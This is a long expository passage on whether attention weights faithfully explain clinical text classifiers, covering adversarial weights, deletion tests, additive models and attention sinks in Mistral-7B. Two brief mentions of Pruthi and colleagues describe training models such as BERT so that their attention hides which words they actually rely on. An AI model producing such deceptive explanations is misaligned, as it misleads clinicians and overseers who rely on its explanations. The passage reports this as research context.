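| Logit | | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| JSD from the original | | 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

"Cough", the darkest word in the original display, can lose all its attention without changing the prediction, because "productive" has the same effect per unit of weight and can take over its share. In the last column, "fever" also loses all its attention, and the weight on "denies" doubles.

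The weights only have to sum to 1 and give a logit of 1.40. Four weights leave some room for choice, and the 2,000 weights of a discharge summary leave far more, so a computer search would very likely find alternatives.

The prediction still constrains the weights. Every set of weights that gives a logit of 1.40 puts between 0.60 and 0.80 of the attention on "productive" and "cough" together, although the prediction doesn't determine the split between them. If only one word in the note had a large positive effect, the weight would have to stay on that word, which is probably what happened with diabetes.

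At the other extreme, if all four tokens had an effect of 1.40, any weights would give the same logit. Recurrent networks can come close to this. Tutek and Šnajder passed each word's state through the classifier on its own, as if it had all the attention weight. In a film review, most words, including those with no sentiment, gave nearly the same probability as the whole text. On news articles that the LSTM classified correctly, the average probability from a single state was 0.89. Almost every state contained the answer, so it hardly mattered which states got the most weight. For anaemia the average was 0.57, little better than a guess, and the weights made a clear difference.

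Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states were by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean state. A value of 1 means all states point the same way. The LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across their tasks, with 0.46 for anaemia and 0.61 for diabetes, while random vectors in the two medical tasks scored only 0.02. When the team trained the LSTM to keep its states different, shuffling the weights changed the output much more. Similarity alone can't explain how much shuffling changes the output, though, because the diabetes model had more similar states than the anaemia model but was more sensitive to shuffling.

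The alternative weights show that the prediction could have come out the same without any attention to "cough". They don't change the fact that "cough" contributed 0.80 of the logit of 1.40 in the original calculation. If a clinician takes the display to mean "without this word the model would have decided otherwise", the weights don't support that conclusion.

The model also never produced the alternative weights, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that its attention layer might be unlikely to do so. A central complaint in Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), was that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them.

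### The same tests on hospital records

Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on clinical notes in 2019, using five prediction tasks. Three used MIMIC-III data to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 conditions. The other two, one for hip replacements and one for knee replacements, used records of 7,174 patients who had these surgeries at Massachusetts General Hospital. The model had to predict which patients would return within 30 days because of complications from the surgery. The team used three encoders: an LSTM, a convolutional network and a projection model.

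The table shows the LSTM's AUC for predicting each outcome, with logistic regression on word counts for comparison. The last two columns show results from an experiment in which the team replaced the learned attention weights.

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Weights replaced after training | Weights replaced before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
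| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 8 to 13 points, or 10 on average. This large gain only brought the LSTM level with logistic regression, a much simpler model. Attention may have helped partly because it can draw on every state directly, whereas an LSTM without it usually has to carry everything it needs through thousands of words to its final state.

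The correlations between attention and gradients again depended heavily on the encoder. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for the negative class and the second for the positive class.

| Task | LSTM | Projection model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Hip complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
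| 25 conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 |

All of these correlations were statistically significant in every note, mostly because the notes contain thousands of words, which makes even a weak relationship easy to detect. The most striking result is in the last row, where the two rankings agree on about 94 per cent of word pairs in the projection model and 62 per cent in the LSTM, for the same task and the same notes.

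Jain and colleagues then shuffled the weights and searched for adversarial ones. Predictions stayed the same in "a significant majority of cases", whichever encoder they used. In one note that mentioned respiratory failure and a tracheostomy, very different weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

The projection model's weights agreed well with the gradients, and its states did not mix information between words, yet different weights still often gave the same prediction. So these alternative weights don't depend on a recurrent network blending its states. They can arise whenever several words have similar effects, as "productive" and "cough" do.

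However, most patients in these tests did not have the outcome. In the hip data, only 75 of the 794 test cases did. If a note contains no sign of a complication, there may be no specific words for attention to focus on, and it is hardly a failure if many different weights lead to "no complication". Jain and Wallace had found that changing the weights mattered more for patients with diabetes than for those without. The claim about a majority of cases covers both classes, so it is weaker evidence about the positive predictions that a clinician would most want explained.

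In a new experiment, Jain and colleagues replaced the attention weights with weights derived from logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each word a coefficient, its log-odds score, which measures how much the word raises or lowers the odds of the outcome. The researchers took the absolute values of these scores and put them through a softmax to get the new weights. A word has the same score wherever it occurs, so "pneumonia" counts as much in "no sign of pneumonia" as in "worsening pneumonia".

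Swapping the log-odds weights into an LSTM that had already learned its own lowered the AUC by 1 to 3 points on three tasks and by 5 on the 25 conditions. The AUC rose by 2 points for knee complications, but such a small difference means little with only 48 positive test cases. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to performance on rare outcomes, fell more, from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions. The learned weights were therefore useful in a way that the log-odds weights could not fully replace.

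When the LSTM was trained with the log-odds weights from the start, though, its AUC was within a point of the usual model's or higher on four tasks, and 3 points higher for hips. The two sets of weights could look very different on the same note. This weakens an argument that seemed to support CAML, that attention must be informative because it makes a model more accurate. In these LSTMs, weights taken from a different model did about as well, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the learned weights correctly explain a prediction.

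### How many items must go before the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that high weights mark the states that matter to the final layer, whether or not those states still represent their words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

In the four-word example, removing "cough" lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.73. Removing "productive" as well lowers it to exactly 0.50. The classification changes to "not pneumonia" only when "fever" is also removed, leaving one of the four words.

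Serrano and Smith used product reviews, film reviews and questions sorted by topic, each with five or ten possible classes. Their first results were for a network that applies its final attention layer to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random sentence, but it changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts.

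Redundancy explains part of this. If a discharge summary mentions heart failure in six places, removing the most heavily weighted mention leaves five others that can support the same classification. An unchanged classification would not make the removed mention a bad explanation.

To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the decision flipped, then did the same with other orders. These included ranking items by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight itself. The second corresponds to ranking tokens by their actual contribution in the pneumonia example. If the items with the highest attention weights were the most important, no other order should regularly flip the decision sooner.

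The gradient order regularly needed fewer removals than the attention order. In every model with an encoder, it was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In 10 of these 16 models, it was faster on more than half of all texts. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the order slightly, but the gradient alone did nearly as well.

Serrano and Smith also had to remove many words before the models changed their decisions. Some models attended to hundreds of words, and those with a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until a very large share of the words had gone. Softmax usually produces a few large weights and many tiny ones, and in many cases the removals had to include large numbers of words with tiny weights. A display with three dark words can therefore wrongly suggest that the decision rests on those three.

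Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder was a convolutional network that looked only at nearby words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient at finding important items. This fits the projection model's results on clinical notes. Attention is a better guide to the words when each state mostly represents its own word.

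These models were trained only to classify. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can also train a model, such as BERT, to keep most of its accuracy while its attention weights hide which words it uses.

### What carries over to transformers

Most of these experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so they don't show how far the criticism applies to transformers. Jain and Wallace listed their focus on recurrent models as a limitation, and Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention. Bastings and Filippova made the same point about the whole debate in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020). *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier studies mostly used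 encoder models, so they show even less about decoders such as Llama and Mistral-7B.

Transformers may be more sensitive to their attention weights than LSTMs are. Neely and colleagues trained versions of an LSTM and DistilBERT with equal attention to every word. On a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, the LSTM's accuracy was 66.7 per cent with learned weights and 65.9 per cent with equal ones, while DistilBERT's was 77.9 and 59.9 per cent. DistilBERT clearly depended on its learned weights. The LSTM barely did, so it is not very surprising that shuffling the weights does little harm in such a model.

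An attention head in a transformer can also produce exactly the same output from different weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that infinitely many sets of weights can generally do this when a text has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have numbers. In BERT, a value vector has 64 numbers, and most clinical notes have far more than 64 tokens. The proof doesn't establish how much those sets differ from the weights shown to the reader, or whether the highlighted words matter to a given diagnosis. Finding that out for ClinicalBERT or a fine-tuned Llama 3 requires experiments on those models.

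## The case for attention under stated conditions

Some researchers hold that attention weights can explain a prediction if the model passes certain tests. Sarah Wiegreffe, who had helped develop CAML, and Yuval Pinter argued for this view in *Attention is not not Explanation*, their reply to Jain and Wallace. They accepted that attention correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from shuffled and adversarial weights.

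Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model one text at a time. But training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, so weights found by searching on a single note don't come from any trained model. To show that a diabetes classifier could just as well attend to other words, a critic would have to train one that does so on every note and still makes the same predictions.

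Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be the only possible one. They saw no reason why a model's own attention weights should be a false explanation just because other weights may give the same prediction.

### Four tests of an attention layer

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of LSTM and much of the same data as Jain and Wallace, including the diabetes and anaemia summaries from MIMIC-III. In the simplest test, they trained the LSTM with equal attention weights on every word. This lowered the F1 score by less than 1 point on the two news datasets, and they dropped both from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The two medical tasks lost the most of the six, 4 points for anaemia and 7 for diabetes.

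They then trained the LSTM from eight different sets of random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied little on sentences from film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable. The variation also makes the attention map harder to trust. If a retrained model would colour different words in the same patient's summary, the colours depend partly on the random starting values.

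In another test, a simpler network that processes each word on its own was trained on the task with its attention weights fixed to the LSTM's. The table gives F1 scores, with the LSTM's for comparison.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
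| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention captures some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model. Part of the advantage probably comes from context, since an LSTM can give "fever" a low weight after "denies", which a network that sees "fever" alone cannot do.

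The result shows that the weights identify words that are informative about the diagnosis, but not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on them. Jain and colleagues had found that an LSTM does well with weights from logistic regression, so weights from one model can be useful in another that works quite differently.

The adversary in the last row came from their fourth test, in which they trained a new model a to imitate the original model b with different attention. For each text, training minimised

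TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the two predictions. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new attention weights differ from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training rewards this difference. A single set of parameters has to keep the predictions close and make the attention weights differ for all the texts at once.

One such model for diabetes had an F1 score of 0.775, the same as the original, although its weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 (the maximum is 0.69). For anaemia, a model with a divergence of 0.48 scored 0.942, slightly above the original. The scores fell clearly only when the divergence neared its maximum. The diabetes score fell to 0.69 at a divergence of 0.65, and the anaemia score to 0.90 at 0.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone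 who expects attention to give the one true explanation of a prediction. They also showed that the weights are much harder to change than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, and especially hard to change for patients with diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest reply was that the adversary's weights worked poorly when used to guide the simple network. This is convincing for film reviews, because the adversary still scored 0.905. The diabetes result is weaker than it looks, because the weights came from a more extreme adversary whose own score had already dropped to 0.69. They report no such test for the milder adversary that had kept its full score. For anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's. They suggested that the task depends on a few telltale words that even an adversary can't avoid. But the simple network scored 0.87 with equal weights, so there was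 little room for any weights to help or harm.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary test but drew few conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data and so attend to similar words. When its weights do differ a lot, it may be attending to other good evidence rather than to irrelevant words.

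### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's tests rely on the assumption that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly. Under that assumption, an explanation that changes while the input and output stay the same is unfaithful. The trained adversary is evidence against attention only under a different assumption, that two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning.

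They left open whether these assumptions are true, and the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason the same way is doubtful in medicine. Suppose every pneumonia patient in the test data has a cough and takes azithromycin. One classifier may rely on the cough and another on the drug. Their predictions would be identical, but faithful explanations of the two should differ.

Deletion tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The phrase "denies fever" violates this assumption because deleting "denies" changes what "fever" contributes.

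Any explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find inputs for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to keep collecting such counterexamples and proposed asking where an explanation is faithful enough. The diabetes results suit this approach, since the attention map may be a fair guide for patients the model classes as diabetic but nearly worthless for the others.

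They did not accept attention as faithful just because it is part of the model. A claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as LIME or SHAP. They also ruled out scoring faithfulness against words that people have marked as important. When a classifier is wrong, a faithful explanation has to show the classifier's bad reasons, and this scoring would penalise it for doing so.

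### Disputes about a word and disputes about facts

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier papers in the debate. Some of the disagreement it describes is about what "explanation" means, which no experiment can decide. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights matter if an explanation has to show what the prediction depended on, but not if it only has to be a plausible account, because several such accounts can be good at once. A clinical paper can easily state which meaning it uses.

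Other disagreements are factual. Bibal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that changing the attention weights did little harm in tasks with a single input text, such as sentiment classification, but a lot in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention. A discharge summary is a single text, so an LSTM that reads one should be insensitive to changes in its attention weights. Yet shuffling the weights did the anaemia classifier a lot of harm, so the type of task is only a rough guide to whether the weights matter.

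Maps with only a few coloured words are easier to read, but whether they are better is also a factual question. According to the review, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that training a model to concentrate its attention generally reduced the agreement between attention and other measures of importance. This evidence is only indirect, because gradients and LIME can mislead too, and Bibal and colleagues considered how to measure faithfulness an open question.

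### Tying the weights to single words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each of the LSTM's states closer to its own word by adding a penalty during training:

penalty = (δ/T) × Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the word's input vector, h_t is its state, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength. In one version of the anaemia model, the penalty lowered the F1 score only from 92.7 to 91.0 per cent but made the predictions far more dependent on the particular weights. Shuffling the weights now lowered the score by 60 points, compared with 14 without the penalty. On other tasks, the benefit often shrank when the LSTM had two or three layers, which is a reason for caution about deep transformers.

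Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a score for each word that ignores context:

c = Σ h_i α_i s_i

The pooled vector c goes to the classifier, as before. The new factor s_i is the same wherever the word occurs, much like a coefficient in logistic regression. Adding it hardly affected accuracy in tests with five encoders, including BERT, and five datasets, including one on anaemia.

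The faithfulness test deleted words in order of importance until the decision flipped. For anaemia, ranking words by attention alone required deleting 28 per cent of the text without the new factor and 24 per cent with it. Ranking them by attention multiplied by its gradient lowered these shares to 10 per cent (about 220 tokens) and 2 per cent (44 tokens).

A word's contribution to the logit is now α_i × s_i × (θ · h_i). The gradient takes s_i into account, but the attention weights shown in the usual coloured note don't. The method therefore improves a score that the note doesn't show, which may be why the benefit depends on the ranking.

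Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their best ranking with three methods that don't use attention. Their ranking needed fewer deletions in 40 of 50 cases, but they ran the other methods on models without the new factor. As with ProtoPatient, the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from differences between the classifiers.

### Training attention on diagnostic evidence

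Attention can also be trained directly. People mark the words that justify a label, and the training rewards the model for attending to them. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) gives the general form:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is high when the model's importance scores differ from the human marks. Bibal and colleagues recommended this approach to improve both accuracy and explanations.

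Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied it to acute appendicitis, pancreatitis and cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), which doctors often confuse. They took 2,143 cases from MIMIC-IV and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The team used clinical guidelines to list the physical examination, laboratory and radiology findings that matter for each disease. A larger Qwen model marked these findings in the records, and people corrected the marks. The team then chose four attention heads in each model whose highest weight often fell on marked text while the model was writing about the diagnosis. Fine-tuning included an extra loss that was lower when these heads put a larger share of their attention on the marked findings. The influence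 of this loss gradually fell to zero by the end of training.

The paper reports an average gain in accuracy of 15.65 per cent over baseline models. The table gives accuracy with parts of the method left out.

| Training | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No marks, no attention loss | 91.6% | 82.2% |
| Marks only | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Marks and attention loss on the selected heads | 95.4% | 90.9% |
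| Marks and attention loss without head selection | 73.9% | 74.2% |

The marks account for most of the improvement, and the attention loss added only about 1 point. The attention loss also shifted errors from one disease to another. With it, Qwen recognised 97 per cent of pancreatitis cases, up from 84 per cent, but 90 per cent of cholecystitis cases, down from 94 per cent.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on 263 patients who had initially been misdiagnosed at a hospital in Hangzhou. Qwen trained with the marks and the attention loss diagnosed 76.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 67.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. This test is harder and more realistic, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the attention loss.

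Higher accuracy doesn't show that the attention became more faithful. The extra loss applied to only four heads, and the rest of the network could still use any other clue in the record. Pruthi and colleagues had used a similar loss for the opposite purpose, to hide their models' reliance on certain words by steering attention away from them. Training can presumably also steer attention towards words a model doesn't use.

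Accuracy can also fall. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that human marks may steer a model away from shortcuts that had raised its score. Such a model could become less accurate but more faithful. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), supervision made attention more plausible, but some instructions to the human annotators seemed to lower classification performance.

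Li and colleagues found that their models' attention was more concentrated on the guideline findings after training. The loss rewarded this concentration, so the result shows that the training worked. It is a measure of plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because the standard of comparison is what people think a good diagnosis should rest on. The collapse in accuracy without head selection shows that attention affects these models' outputs, but not whether a given diagnosis depended on the findings that the selected heads attended to.

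To check this, *Attend to Evidence* (2026), which trains attention in models that process images and text, masks the marked evidence and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking an irrelevant region of the same size and shape. It also blocks attention to the evidence and compares the result with that of blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere. The equivalent for Li and colleagues' records would be to delete the guideline findings from one copy of the records and equally long passages from another.

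### Scores that add up to the prediction

A developer can also build a classifier whose explanation is part of the calculation. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, did this with a model called CALM, which is unrelated to CAML despite the name. A language model reads each section of a patient's note separately and gives it a score ℓ_i. The logit is the average of the M section scores plus a constant:

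logit = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_M)/M + b

Suppose a note has four sections with scores of 4.0, 2.0, 0.6 and −1.0, and b is zero. The logit is 1.40, as in the pneumonia example, and the display can show exactly how much each section added or subtracted. Each score depends only on its own section, because the model processes the sections separately. Attention weights don't show exactly how much each section contributed, and they don't isolate one section's information from another's.

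K and colleagues tested CALM on predicting deaths among intensive care patients, using up to seven language models. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by about 0.03 on admission notes from MIMIC-III and by 0.02 when they first converted the notes into 50 questions and answers. It did not fall on long discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. Part of the drop occurs because CALM cannot combine sections, and a laboratory value may be alarming only at a certain age. Training CALM to imitate an ordinary fine-tuned model recovered some of the lost performance.

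The scores also exposed behaviour a doctor would question. On the admission notes, the allergies section was among the most influential for predicting death. In the question-and-answer version, "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" got different risk scores although they mean the same thing. Neither result is medically plausible, but both are faithful to the model, and a developer can act on them.

CALM's guarantee applies only to whole sections. If "present illness" raises a patient's predicted risk, the display doesn't show which words in the section raised it, and the language model's processing of those words is as opaque as any other language model's. A high score doesn't mean that the section's contents cause death. K and colleagues warn that a drug may raise the predicted risk merely because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

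### Conditions for accepting an attention map

An attention map offers detail at the level of words, which CALM does not, but without CALM's guarantee. On the middle position, a clinician could accept one as an explanation if the following conditions hold:

- The developers say whether the map is meant to show what the prediction depended on or only to offer a plausible reason.
- The classifier gets clearly worse when they train it with equal weights.
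- Retraining it from other starting values highlights much the same words in the same note.
- Deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction more than deleting equally many others, for wrong predictions as well as right ones.
- The developers limit their claim to the model, the diagnosis and the kind of note they tested.

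## What attention weights measure inside Mistral-7B

Most of the experiments so far used networks with a single attention layer, where a token's weight and its value vector together determine what the token adds to the logit. Mistral-7B, an open language model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has 32 attention layers. A developer can fine-tune it to classify clinical notes and highlight words by their attention weights in the usual way. But the model does far more computation between a highlighted word and the class score, and a word's weight can differ from its contribution for several reasons.

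### From a note to a class score

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all. Every token has a state of 4,096 numbers. Each head uses queries, keys and values of 128 numbers, and the heads in a layer share keys and values in groups of four to save memory. The four heads in a group can give the word "fever" different weights, but they all take the same value vector from it.

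A decoder token can't attend to later tokens, so word order in clinical text affects what each token's state can contain. In "pneumonia was ruled out", the state at "pneumonia" can't contain information from "ruled out" in any layer, so an attention map that colours "pneumonia" marks a state that doesn't reflect the exclusion. In an encoder such as BERT, that state could reflect it.

The original Mistral-7B also has a sliding window, which lets a token attend directly only to about the last 4,096 tokens. Information can still travel further across layers. Token 4,500 can draw on token 500 in one layer, and token 8,000 can draw on token 4,500 in the next. Over 32 layers, this gives a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens. In a discharge summary of 6,000 tokens, the last token's weight on roughly the first 1,900 is zero in every layer. An attention map for that token would therefore show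 no weight on a presenting complaint recorded there, even if the prediction depended on it.

Not every version has this window. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists it for version 0.1 and lists the instruction-tuned version 0.2 without it. According to Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, version 0.2 also accepts about 32,000 tokens, up from 8,000. The entries for version 0.3 don't mention a window. A clinical paper that displays attention over long notes therefore needs to name the version, or readers can't tell whether the model gave a blank passage little attention or couldn't attend to it.

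Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library includes a ready-made classifier version of Mistral-7B (*Transformers documentation*). It adds one linear layer that computes the class scores from the final state of the last token. When the software processes several notes at once, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, so the classifier has to find the last real token in each note. It can pick the wrong token without any warning. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* corrected this error in the classifier for BioGPT, a biomedical decoder. When the padding came first, the classifier used an earlier token and returned wrong scores.

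The library can also return every head's grid of attention weights. For a note of 2,000 tokens, the last token's rows alone contain about two million weights.

### Where the attention goes

In November 2026, Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60 per cent of the attention went to attention sinks. The share was highest in layer 2, at 84 per cent, and lowest in layers 0 and 13, at 35 to 39 per cent. The table shows where the rest went. Its last column multiplies Oskin's shares by the 40 per cent of attention that did not go to sinks.

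| Destination | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Function words further back | 17.3% | 7% |
| Other, such as repeated words and sentence starts | 11.7% | 5% |

In a long discharge summary, most of the evidence for a diagnosis is more than 64 tokens before the end. Content words at that distance received only about 7 per cent of all attention in the census. But this figure averages over many positions in the text, and a classifier's last token may attend quite differently after fine-tuning.

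Oskin studied an untuned model on novels, which differ from clinical notes in ways that affect the count. The census counted as sinks the start token (an artificial token in front of the text), the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any token that drew more than 5 per cent of a passage's attention. The first 64 tokens of a clinical note often give the patient's age, sex and complaint. If "productive cough" appears there, the census would count attention to it as sink attention. Notes also usually have many more line breaks than novels. The 60 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for clinical text, and it would be a mistake to subtract it from an attention map as if it were all noise.

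Sinks also appear under a different definition. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, looked only at the first token and counted the heads that gave it more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. In Mistral-7B, 97 per cent of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text. In the chat version 88 per cent did, so further training had removed few of the sinks, and a fine-tuned clinical classifier would probably keep most of them too. These figures come from texts of only 64 tokens, and Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with sinks tends to fall as texts get longer.

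### Why models have sinks

The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when no token is useful to the head. Gu and colleagues found that the excess weight goes to the first token, making it an attention sink. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so it gets a high score whatever the query. Its value vector is much shorter than other tokens' and adds little to the weighted average. No sinks appeared when the team trained small models, with up to a billion parameters, using a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1.

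The first token's meaning has little to do with whether it becomes an attention sink. On sequences of randomly chosen tokens, 75 per cent of Mistral-7B's heads still had a sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks limit how much attention layers mix information between tokens. Too much mixing would make the tokens' states increasingly alike. A head that puts its weight on a token with a tiny value vector leaves the states almost unchanged. The researchers tested this in Google's Gemma 7B by replacing a single word, for example "greatest" with "best". The change spread to the other tokens' states much more strongly when the researchers removed the start token.

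They also examined a head that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe. It then puts its weight on the apostrophe, which has the longest value vector in the text. Otherwise it puts its weight on the start token, which has the shortest value vector, so a high weight there means the head is doing almost nothing.

The two accounts fit together well, but the detailed measurements come from Llama and Gemma, and the cause may differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced GPT-2's sink to how the model encodes the first position. Giving the first token the second position's encoding cut its average share of attention from 56 to 2 per cent, while blanking out the start token's own content changed nothing. Other models have sinks even though they lack parts of this mechanism.

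Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, looked for the extremely large numbers that accompany attention sinks in a token's state. In Mistral-7B, they found these numbers at the start token when there was one, and otherwise at the first full stop rather than the first word. A developer who leaves out the start token may therefore get an attention map whose darkest mark is a full stop, perhaps the one after "Dr".

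### The four-word example with a sink

The pneumonia classifier from the earlier example had a logit of 1.40. Suppose the input now includes a start token with an attention weight of 0.60 and a value vector of zero. The four words share the remaining 0.40 in the same proportions as before.

| Token | Attention weight | Effect on the logit at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
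| denies | 0.04 | −1.0 | −0.04 |
| fever | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| productive | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| cough | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.56 |

The logit falls to 0.56, and the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.80 to 0.64. The token with the highest weight contributes nothing and, as before, no weight shows that "denies" lowered the score.

The start token still affects the result because it takes attention weight away from the words. Deleting it would bring the logit back up to 1.40, a bigger change than deleting any single word would cause, so a deletion test would rank a token with no content as the most important. Deletion tests on decoders should therefore leave the start token in place.

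A simple remedy is to hide the sink. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) set the start token's attention to zero before displaying maps from six models that combine medical images with text. In the pneumonia example, this helps the reader compare the words, since "cough" is now the darkest. But if the display also scales the remaining weights up to sum to 1, they become 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. These are the same weights as in the classifier without a sink, which gave a probability of 0.80, so the reader can no longer see that attention reduced the effect of the evidence.

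Hiding the start token still leaves other sinks in the map. In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) listed the tokens that drew more than five times the average attention in Llama2-7B-chat. The start token made up 48 per cent of the cases, full stops 29 per cent, line breaks 19 per cent and colons 2 per cent. Clinical notes are full of line breaks and headings such as "Allergies:", so a map of a note could easily have dozens of dark marks that are no use to a doctor.

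Erasing all punctuation from the map would remove too much, because some heads apparently rely on these later sinks. When Yu and colleagues reduced the attention to them in one head at a time, accuracy on a general knowledge test rose in more than three quarters of cases but fell in others.

### What a token passes on

A sink is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that a weight says nothing about the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output y of a head as a sum over the n tokens:

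y = α₁f(x₁) + … + α_n f(x_n), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here x is a token's state, W_V and b_V turn it into the value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. The token's contribution is αf(x), and Kobayashi and colleagues measured its size by its length, ‖αf(x)‖. A token with a low attention weight can therefore contribute more than one with a high weight if its f(x) is long enough.

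They applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The classification token, the separator token between paragraphs and the punctuation marks had high weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out.

For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and the length of f(x) typically stayed within 22 per cent of its average for the head. Once sinks and punctuation are excluded, the weights within one head of BERT are therefore a fair guide to how much each word passes on, except for frequent words. These had shorter vectors but not lower weights, so a map of the weights colours "the" too strongly compared with "sepsis".

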